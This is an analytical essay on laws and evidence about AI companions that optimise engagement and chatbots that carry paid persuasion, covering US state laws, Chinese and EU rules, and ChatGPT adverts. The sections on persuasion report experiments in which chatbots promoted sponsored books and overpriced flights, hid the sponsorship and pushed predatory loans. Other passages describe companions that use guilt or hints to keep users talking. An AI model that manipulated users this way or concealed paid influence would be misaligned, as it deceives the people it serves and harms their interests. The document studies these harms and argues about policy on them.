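Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count a companion as harmful if people are worse off than they would be with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man who chats until 2 a.m. might be better off than if he had nobody to talk to, but worse off than with a companion that let him go to bed.

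Most research on loneliness compares using an AI companion with having none, or with some other way of passing the time. Rules on commercial optimization leave the product on sale, so judging their effect means comparing one companion design with another. Knox and colleagues suggest several ways optimizing for engagement could lead to harm, for example by producing relationships that never reach a natural end. They describe these as hypotheses for others to test.

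Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing one. They recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. To do this they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to such behaviour, called a steering vector, and added more or less of it while the model was writing:

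new activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

Each person got a chatbot with one of five λ settings, chosen at random. The chatbot was effusive at λ = 1, normal at 0 and cold at −1. The table compares people who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) with people who had a cold one (λ below 0).

| Outcome | Difference with a warm chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0–100) | +7.4 |
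| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm chatbot was 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder about losing it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people "wanting" the chatbot more while "liking" it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. About 23% of participants showed this pattern to some degree. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more developed it.

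Calling that person addicted would be a mistake. The researchers sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over a few weeks, and someone can be sad to finish an enjoyable experiment without having a problem. The figures for emotional and social health are more informative. They rule out all but small average effects over a month, so the warmth did no measurable harm or good.

The trial shows that a company choosing between the two chatbots after a single conversation, as developers often do when they collect users' preferences, would overestimate how much people would like the warm one a month later. Gruber and Köszegi's smokers make a similar mistake when they give too much weight to the present. Attachment and engagement were highest at about λ = 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about 0.3. On these figures, a company would still gain by making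 its chatbot somewhat warmer, but would put people off by making it too warm.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Yet for a given amount of use, people who had the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This comparison favors the engaging voice, because adjusting for the amount of use removes any harm the voice causes by increasing use. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that whatever increases use must be bad for users.

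Both trials are seriously limited because their participants were mostly ordinary adults who chatted for a few minutes a day. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under half an hour a day. If companions resemble gambling, the harm will fall mainly on a small group who use them far more than this, and averaging their results with everyone else's would hide it.

Trials of this size can't detect rare disasters either. JCOTS notes that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, and that OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths by November 2025. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably have no cases, but there would be thousands among tens of millions of users. Reports of individual tragedies can't establish how often they happen or whether the chatbot was to blame,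 but they contrast with the reassuring averages in the trials, and a regulator can't ignore them.

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there was little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though evidence of a correlation was growing. It recommended legislation despite this uncertainty, because some users had come to serious harm and voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media. A government that prefers to wait for proof should at least identify how that proof could be obtained.

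The companies could supply much of this evidence cheaply. In its retention tests, Chai had already randomly assigned new users to a companion tuned for engagement or one that wasn't, with at least 10,000 people in each group, and followed them for 30 days. A short questionnaire about loneliness and time spent with friends, sent to everyone on the last day, could have detected an average difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Chai would also have had to persuade people who had deleted the app to answer, since they might be the ones who were better off.

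## Which limits on AI companions are already law?

Most legal limits on how AI companions hold people's attention protect children. California, Washington and New York have all passed laws against chatbots that flatter under-18s, pursue them romantically or press them to come back, though the main duties don't begin until 2027. Adults in those states mainly get a notice that the chatbot isn't human and a referral to a crisis line if they mention suicide. China's rules, in force since July 2026, go further for adults. Unlike Sweden's rules on wine, none of these laws restricts who may profit from supplying the product.

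By July 2026, 12 states had some kind of chatbot safety law, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced that year. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told LaCasse that California's and New York's latest laws are the most comprehensive.

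### What California cut from SB 243

As first drafted in early 2025, California's SB 243 would have restricted engagement optimization for all users. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging more use. The second restriction could have prohibited Chai's practice of showing whichever reply was most likely to keep the user talking.

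Legislators removed both restrictions from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law requires operators to tell people that a companion is artificial if they might reasonably mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who raise these subjects to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind the child to take a break at least every three hours.

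The reminder is the only remaining part of the attempt to limit engagement. A child can ignore it, and one who stops after two and a half hours never sees it. The notices are only warnings, and the suicide protocol limits the product's content without changing the operator's incentive to prolong conversations.

The original wording also had a problem. Read literally, a ban on encouraging use might have penalised a company for improving its chatbot. Chai's users, for example, came back more often when the company trained its chatbot to avoid replies they rejected. A narrower clause could have fixed this. Legislators dropped the ban on unpredictable rewards even though it didn't have this problem.

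Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that month, AB 1064. Its first draft would have banned companion chatbots for minors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators softened this to banning chatbots that could foreseeably harm children in certain ways, but Newsom still thought the bill might keep minors off chatbots altogether. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* reported that child advocates had argued the bill protected children better than SB 243.

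### California's time limits and advertising rules for children

Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119. It restores some of what SB 243 had lost, but only for children. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text, whose main commercial restrictions are these:

| Rule for users under 18 | Type of limit | Can a parent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per session and two hours a day | Design | Yes |
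| No memory carried over between conversations | Design | Yes |
| No push notifications | Promotion | Yes |
| No simulated romance or excessive praise | Design | No |
| No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | Promotion and design | No |
| No spending requests framed as needed to keep the relationship | Promotion | No |
| No adverts targeted using what the child confides | Promotion | No |

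The first three rules are default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. A teenager whose parents never set up an account is therefore limited to two hours a day, though parents who do have one can remove the limit. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator can leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop old conversations from weakening its safety measures. Parents of younger children must also be able to block access completely.

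The two-hour daily limit is more than four times the daily average of the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial, though some teenagers surely chat for longer than those adults did. The limit covers all of one operator's companions together, but a child who runs out of time can switch to another company's app, much as gamblers can get around a deposit limit by opening a second account.

The spending rule restricts manipulative sales pitches but still allows sales. A message warning a girl that her companion will forget her unless she upgrades would break the rule, but a shop page offering the same upgrade would not. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent such pitches, and the same standard applies to praise, romance and pressure to return. A company that tried seriously but sometimes failed would therefore have a defence.

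SB 1119 also restricts advertising inside the companion. An operator may not target a child with adverts based on her activity on other businesses' websites and apps, or on personal information from her chats. It may choose adverts based on her age, rough location, device or the goods and services she shows interest in during the session. It must label these adverts and may not use this information to build a profile of her.

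If a 15-year-old writes that she hates her skin, the operator is not allowed to use this to sell her acne cream. If she writes that she wants new running shoes, the operator may show her an advert for some. The line is less clear if she writes that she wants a cream because she hates her skin, since she is both confiding a feeling and expressing interest in a product. The duty to keep improper adverts out of the conversation also does not cover recommendations that a user explicitly asks for.

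A ban on dark patterns covers only the design of the safety features and controls. It would stop an operator from spreading the notification settings across several screens, as Linky did, but not from making the "subscribe" button huge and the "X" beside it tiny.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of many of the safety duties. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000.

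Independent auditors must also check compliance, starting by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The combined revenue of companion apps was well below that in 2025, so most specialist companion companies probably won't be audited before 2032, while the makers of the big general assistants will be.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors with no delayed start, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new limits for children don't begin until 1 July. As written, SB 1119 therefore ends the break reminder six months before its replacement begins.

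### Washington and New York

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to describing engagement optimization as researchers have observed it. The House-passed version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its examples include reminding the child to come back for emotional support, praising the child excessively to prolong use, and asking for gifts to maintain the relationship.

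Another example is simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the child wants to end a conversation or delete her account. De Freitas and colleagues tested several replies to a goodbye that match this description, such as a companion's claim to exist only for the user. But in the reply that held people longest, the companion simulated no distress and merely hinted that there was something left to say. The bill also lists discouraging breaks, and a prosecutor could argue that the hint was designed to do that. The company could answer that the hint aroused curiosity but did not prolong an emotional relationship.

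New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is broader and vaguer. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to minors. Several concern suicide, sex and secrecy. Others include flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about the child's emotions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a relationship with the child.

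The clause on engagement covers only outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the companion's safety guardrails. An operator may still train its chatbot to lengthen conversations as long as this doesn't override a guardrail, a term the law doesn't define. Suppose two companies train their companions to keep children talking at midnight, and only one has a rule about bedtime. That company might break the law by overriding its own rule, while the other wouldn't violate this clause because it has no such rule to override.

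New York's other prohibitions do more to limit engagement. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an analysis in which the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state's 2025 companion law treated unsolicited emotional questions as part of what makes a chatbot a companion. The new law makes the same behaviour unlawful with minors. Children may still use chatbots in New York, but a chatbot without any of the 12 features is not much of a companion, so the design limits come close to prohibiting companions for under-18s.

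The limits also apply well beyond companion apps. New York's law covers any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", except those that can discuss only matters within a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and those that businesses use internally. The law therefore appears to cover general assistants, including when a child uses one for homework.

Washington and New York treat users of unknown age differently. Washington's duties apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed at minors, so a company with a general audience has some reason not to ask users their age. New York removes that incentive by prohibiting the listed features for every user until the operator has checked that the user isn't a minor. From January, companies must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that doesn't depend solely on a government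 ID (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

New York is also stricter about mistakes. Its law has no "reasonable measures" standard and covers features that produce a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa notes that this leaves unclear whether a single stray compliment could make a company liable. The attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation. Because a language model's output is partly random, no developer can promise that it will never flatter a child. California's standard suits the technology better, though it also makes it easier for a careless company to argue that it tried to comply.

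New York legislators broadened the bill's flattery clause and narrowed its enforcement as it advanced. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The final text dropped that condition. Another early version let users sue for punitive damages, and the Business Council of New York State warned of "unquantifiable litigation risk" in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The signed law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

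Under the signed text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and an approval memo that may affect the date. Governors of New York often use these memos to record changes that legislators have agreed to make later. A memo can't amend a law, so companies should plan for January unless the legislature passes an amendment.

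### Should a companion remember a child?

California and New York both restrict chatbots' memory, but New York gives parents no way to turn it back on. Operators in New York may not use health information or other personal matters that a child revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa repeats the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using what she said earlier to warn her.

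The evidence that memory increases engagement is weak, since Kirk and colleagues found no such effect in their trial. Legislators may still have good reasons to restrict memory, including privacy. California at least lets parents allow it if they want its benefits, such as an allergy warning.

Critics object that the New York law will make useful products worse. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies might have to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that the vague wording raises free-speech concerns, which a court may have to settle. Gluck, who is not an industry lobbyist, also told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes both Gluck and Jim Steyer of the campaign group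 Common Sense Media, who called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. Gluck and Steyer could both be right, because the vague wording also makes the law so broad.

Another New York rule, part of a budget law described by Ungovr, covers social media, gaming and messaging platforms that minors are likely to use. From January 2027, these platforms must turn AI companion features off by default for minors.

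### What the laws do for adults

The notice and suicide protocol in California's SB 243 apply to adults. Washington's bill requires companies to remind all users that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. New York's 2025 companion law also requires notices and safeguards for adults, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. All three measures allow a company to use guilt to keep a lonely adult in a conversation, as long as it has met any age-check duty and doesn't claim that a human is typing.

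Adults may get some protection indirectly. In New York, a user who never proves her age should get a version without flattery or simulated affection, if the company serves her at all. California lets an operator skip age checks if it applies the child protections to everyone, and the operator may relax the default settings only for people it actually knows are adults. The service could therefore log an adult out after an hour. Legislators adopted these rules to protect children, but they work somewhat like opt-in access to a riskier product.

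Older consumer law also applies. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. States can use such suits to punish deception, but a companion that tells users it is a machine can still be very hard to leave.

China regulates the relationship between companions and adults more directly. Its measures cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft barred providers from designing these services to replace human company or make users emotionally dependent. It also required providers to watch for signs of dependence, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and let people leave an emotional companion easily. All of these duties covered adults. The draft also required a guardian's consent for children to use emotional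 companionship services and added safeguards for older people. The final measures may differ in detail.

A rule about design goals targets engagement optimization directly, but to enforce it a regulator has to find out what the company was aiming for. Chai published its aim and its method, which would make the case easy, but most companies don't. The exit rule is simpler to check, because an inspector can open the app and say goodbye. However, a reply that tempts the user to stay doesn't prevent her from leaving.

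Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This protects adults too. But a company can argue that an extra minute of chatting isn't significant harm, and a regulator would struggle to prove the total effect of a thousand such minutes. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness.

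### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, in November 2026 that addresses addictive features and chatbots. The European Parliament and the member states can still rewrite it, and no company has to obey it yet. A 2024 Commission review of consumer law had found that existing rules dealt poorly with dark patterns and addictive design, including features that push people to spend more time or money than they intended.

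In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the Parliament went further, calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, and for platforms to switch off addictive features for minors by default. If the final act also limited such features for adults, it could cover much of what was cut from SB 243.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Congress in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Another bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use AI companions with a parent's consent. Neither bill would do much to limit engagement optimization for adults. Levy reports that Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October 2026, and President Trump had warned the states against regulating it.

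### Who may supply a companion?

None of the American laws requires a companion company to be a non-profit, caps its profits or reserves the market for a public body. SB 1119 exempts universities that offer chatbots only for education and employers that offer them only at work. Washington's bill excludes educational entities. These exemptions depend partly on who the supplier is, but they are meant to spare certain uses, and they don't keep commercial companies out of the market. A non-profit companion for the general public would face the same duties as Replika.

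In June 2026, New York legislators passed a bill that would ban the sale of children's toys containing chatbots for five years (City & State, 2026). The bill comes closer to a supply limit, but it would apply to every seller, including charities, so it would be a temporary prohibition of one product.

China has the most control over suppliers, because companies generally need to register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. The state can therefore keep a company out of the market, but registration doesn't change what a registered company earns from a dependent user.

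The age limits and bans on particular features also leave the business model in place. The three state laws do not restrict advertising for companions themselves, so a company may promote an AI girlfriend to adults on billboards. The table leaves out content rules that have little to do with revenue.

| Law | Who gets protection | What it restricts | Type of limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
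| California SB 243, since January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Little beyond a three-hourly break reminder for minors | Mostly warnings | Injured users, through lawsuits |
| California SB 1119, mainly from July 2027 | Under-18s | Session length, memory, notifications, spending requests and targeted adverts | Promotion and design | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
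| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Known minors and users of chatbots directed at minors | Manipulative engagement techniques | Promotion and design | Attorney general, and consumers who lose money or property |
| New York S9051B, from January 2027 | Under-18s and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | Flattery, simulated relationships, memory, and engagement that overrides guardrails | Design | Attorney general |
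| China's measures, since July 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards children and older people | Designing for dependence and obstructing exit, in the 2025 draft | Design | Cyberspace regulators |
| EU AI Act's manipulation ban, since February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Design | National authorities |

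## How could paid persuasion by chatbots be restricted?

Governments could restrict paid persuasion with anything from a "sponsored" label to a ban on training chatbots to persuade for clients. In the best experiment so far, labels did little to protect people when the chatbot itself made the sales pitch. Keeping adverts out of the chatbot's answers looks more promising, because sponsors gain much less from a prominent position than from a chatbot that argues for their product. OpenAI already promises to keep ChatGPT's adverts and answers apart, but few laws would stop it from combining them if it labelled the result.

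An AI companion that promotes a mattress can tailor its pitch to the user. If she objects to the price, it can suggest paying monthly, and if she mentioned back pain in an earlier conversation, it can bring that up. A banner advert for the same mattress looks the same to everyone, and readers can scroll past it or block it. A human salesman can tailor his pitch too, but the user would normally know that he works for the shop.

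### Adverts in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The adverts had reached Britain by 11 August. By 21 October they were running in 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them.

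The adverts appear in a labelled box below ChatGPT's answer, or on the screen while ChatGPT makes an image. To choose one, a language model reads several turns of the conversation to work out what the user wants, and the system then runs an auction, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, each advertiser's score is

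score = bid × relevance

and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a mattress company bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9, and a casino bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. The mattress company wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays $1.67.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the company's limits on advertising. Advertisers can't influence answers, and by default the chat model can't see the adverts. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but can't see conversations. OpenAI doesn't accept political adverts or place any advert near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. If personalization is on, OpenAI may use past chats and stored memories to choose adverts, though it didn't initially offer this in most of Europe. Users who turn personalization off still get adverts based on the current conversation.

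These limits are voluntary, and OpenAI keeps revising them. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the marketing-software company SE Ranking, found adverts on 29% of healthcare prompts. These adverts don't necessarily break OpenAI's rule, because someone comparing health insurers may not be discussing her own health, but they show how much the rule's effect depends on which conversations OpenAI decides it covers.

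Microsoft also sells adverts that it keeps separate from its assistant's answers, and Google sells adverts in its AI search results. Anthropic has promised that its assistant, Claude, will carry no adverts or unsolicited product placements.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and more than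 a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then adapted the method Chai had used to keep people talking. They trained the scoring model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change people's opinions most. This raised a small free model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. An advertiser could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

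Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the free models, the training increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Telling models to use plenty of facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other instruction, but GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

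A rule against false statements might make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so false claims may not be what persuades people. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

Personal information helped surprisingly little. Giving models details about the user added less than half a point on average.

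These results may not carry over to shopping. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and few would choose to spend nine minutes debating government policy with a chatbot, though they might spend that long discussing running shoes. Chatbots are also a concern even if they are no more persuasive than human salespeople, because a company can run millions of chatbot conversations at once. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomized trials that found AI about as persuasive as people.

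### Do people notice sponsored recommendations?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on shopping. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly labeled a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Those who had noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

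| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

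The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. The labelled test also ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is imperfect. Even a 12-point fall would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book.

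The labels may have failed because they marked only the sponsored books, so readers weren't warned that the chatbots were also underselling the others. The chatbots added caveats about those books or gave them short, flat descriptions, and these tactics predicted the final choice better than praise did. Sometimes the chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

It isn't clear that the persuasion left anyone worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping them fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. But the books were cheap and came from lists of readers' favourites, so a bad choice cost very little compared with, say, a bad loan.

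In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which the sponsored choice was clearly worse for the user. They told 23 models to favour certain airlines, without strictly requiring it, and had simulated customers ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so only 28% of the time, but in another test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended harmful services such as predatory loans 71% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but these results show that a model's good performance on one test does not rule out very poor performance on another.

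### Labels

The mildest rule would require operators to label anything a sponsor has paid for, which would deprive users of almost nothing useful. An inspector would compare the operator's contracts with its conversation logs to check that all sponsored content was clearly labeled.

Deciding what to label is the hard part. If an airline pays a commission on every ticket, the payment may affect the whole comparison, including what the chatbot says about other airlines. Labeling the entire answer would be more honest than labeling only the recommended flight, but people might learn to ignore a label that appeared on every answer.

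### Separating adverts from answers

A stricter rule would keep adverts separate from the chatbot's answers, as ChatGPT does now. An inspector would look at the screen and check that the model writing the answers receives no information about sponsors. Users would lose relevant paid recommendations within an answer, such as a hotel offer in the middle of a travel plan, but they could still see the offer below it.

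The book experiment suggests that putting sponsored content in a separate box would remove much of a sponsor's advantage. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The researchers didn't test a separate box, though, and the text in a box can still adapt to what the user has just said.

### Banning targeting based on conversations

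A government could also bar operators from using what people tell a chatbot to choose which adverts they see. A narrow ban would cover only earlier conversations and memories. A user asking about mattresses could still see mattress adverts, but the operator couldn't use what she confided last month. A full ban would also cover the current conversation, so the operator could use little more than her general location and device.

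Inspectors could use pairs of test accounts to check from outside whether a chatbot's adverts draw on earlier conversations. One account would mention gambling debts on Monday, and both would ask for a soup recipe on Tuesday. If only the first kept getting adverts for loans, inspectors could ask the operator to explain the difference. Researchers have already used 91 simulated accounts to study ChatGPT's adverts, and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

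Personal information had a small effect in the political experiments, which weakens the case for this rule. But those experiments measured whether personal details made an argument more persuasive. Advertisers also use such details to decide whom to approach and when, and a loan advert can do the most harm when someone has just admitted to being desperate for money.

Restricting paid persuasion would make adverts less relevant and leave less money for free services. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year. That is at most about a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users, so losing part of it wouldn't yet threaten free access. But advertising revenue is growing quickly, and the narrow ban would cost much less than the full one.

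### Banning paid influence over answers

Separation alone wouldn't stop an operator from training its chatbot to speak well of big advertisers. A further rule would prohibit payments from affecting answers, even if the answers were labelled. An inspector checking compliance would need the chatbot's instructions and training records, and ideally a version of the chatbot with the sponsorship switched off.

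The inspector could then ask both versions the same questions. Suppose the chatbot recommends a brand 20% of the time without sponsorship. If sponsorship raises this to 60%, about 20 questions to each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100 questions to each version, which a computer could still ask easily. Large effects would therefore be hard to hide from a regulator with access to both versions.

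Outsiders have less evidence about whether advertisers influence a chatbot's answers. SE Ranking found that in 96% of advert placements, the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the answers are independent, because a chatbot can favour a company without citing it, or cite it for good reasons.

A ban on paid influence would also prohibit some useful services. A free travel assistant might be funded by commissions and still find people cheaper flights than they would find alone. The law could let it charge every airline the same commission, which would remove its reason to favour one airline over another, although a percentage commission would still reward it for selling more expensive tickets. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a shop's own chatbot may push the goods with the highest profit margin, as a human shop assistant might.

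### Banning training for persuasion

The strictest rule would ban training a chatbot to change people's beliefs or purchases on a client's behalf. It would apply even to a clearly labelled sales chatbot that the user has chosen to talk to. An inspector would examine what the training rewarded. Developers could reward accuracy, but not sales or changes of opinion.

Banning all paid persuasion by chatbots would prevent more useful activity than narrower restrictions would. A health department might pay for a chatbot that persuades smokers to quit or parents to vaccinate their children, and a charity might use one to raise money. Exempting good causes would require the government to decide which causes are good.

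The rule would also miss the easiest method, which is to instruct a model to persuade. Salvi and colleagues simply told ordinary commercial models to promote certain books. The rule would have to cover instructions as well as training, and even then someone could train a small free model at home. It makes most sense as an addition to the ban on paid influence, for large operators whose records a regulator can inspect.

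### Rules already in force

Ordinary consumer law already requires something close to labelling. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further. Political adverts must carry a label and name the sponsor, with details of who paid and how much. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. The rules cover paid political messages in any medium, so they should apply if a party pays a chatbot company to argue its case, but they don't cover adverts for ordinary products. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts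 in the EU rather than comply, which also deprived small campaigns of a cheap way to reach voters.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation can cover commercial persuasion, but the Act's preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban therefore does not stop a chatbot from persuading someone to buy a different novel, but it might stop one from using deception to push someone in debt into a ruinous loan.

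Utah has the most specific rule. Its HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can offer it. These chatbots may advertise a product in conversation only if they clearly label the advert and disclose any sponsorship. Suppliers may not use what the user says to decide whether to show an advert, what to advertise or how to present it, except when advertising the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still suggest seeing a licensed professional.

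Utah's law combines labels with a nearly full ban on targeting from conversations, but doesn't require adverts to be kept separate from the chatbot's replies. A therapy chatbot could still recommend a sponsored mattress, as long as it labelled the advert and didn't choose it because the user said she was tired. The law also doesn't cover most companions and general assistants, although people confide in them too. California's SB 1119 will restrict targeting more widely, but only for children.

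### The case for disclosure alone

Adverts pay for services that many people couldn't otherwise afford, and adults are used to judging sales talk. Consumers surveyed for Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* mostly accepted adverts in return for free access, though they disliked the blurring of information and promotion. People who want no adverts can pay, use Claude, or accept tighter limits on ChatGPT's free plan. A label tells everyone else what is an advert, and a regulator doesn't have to decide which recommendations are good.

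Users may also be able to protect themselves by asking for the options in a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated some of Wu and colleagues' tests with a prompt of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) making this request. The prompt removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all 12 models tested, except for harmful products. If this works, operators could offer the request as a button, which would be far less intrusive than having their training records inspected.

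Stricter rules might also push marketing into less visible places, as the American broadcast ban pushed cigarette adverts into print. Companies already write web pages designed to get their products into chatbots' answers, which is harder to see than a labelled advert. None of the five rules would stop this, because the companies don't pay the operator for it.

These are good arguments for letting operators sell labelled adverts beside an answer. They are much weaker for adverts inside the answer, because most participants in the book experiment chose what the sponsor wanted despite a warning. The table prompt helps only people who think to use it, and only 22% of participants in the unlabelled version of that experiment noticed any bias. The prompt also failed for harmful products, where people most need protection.

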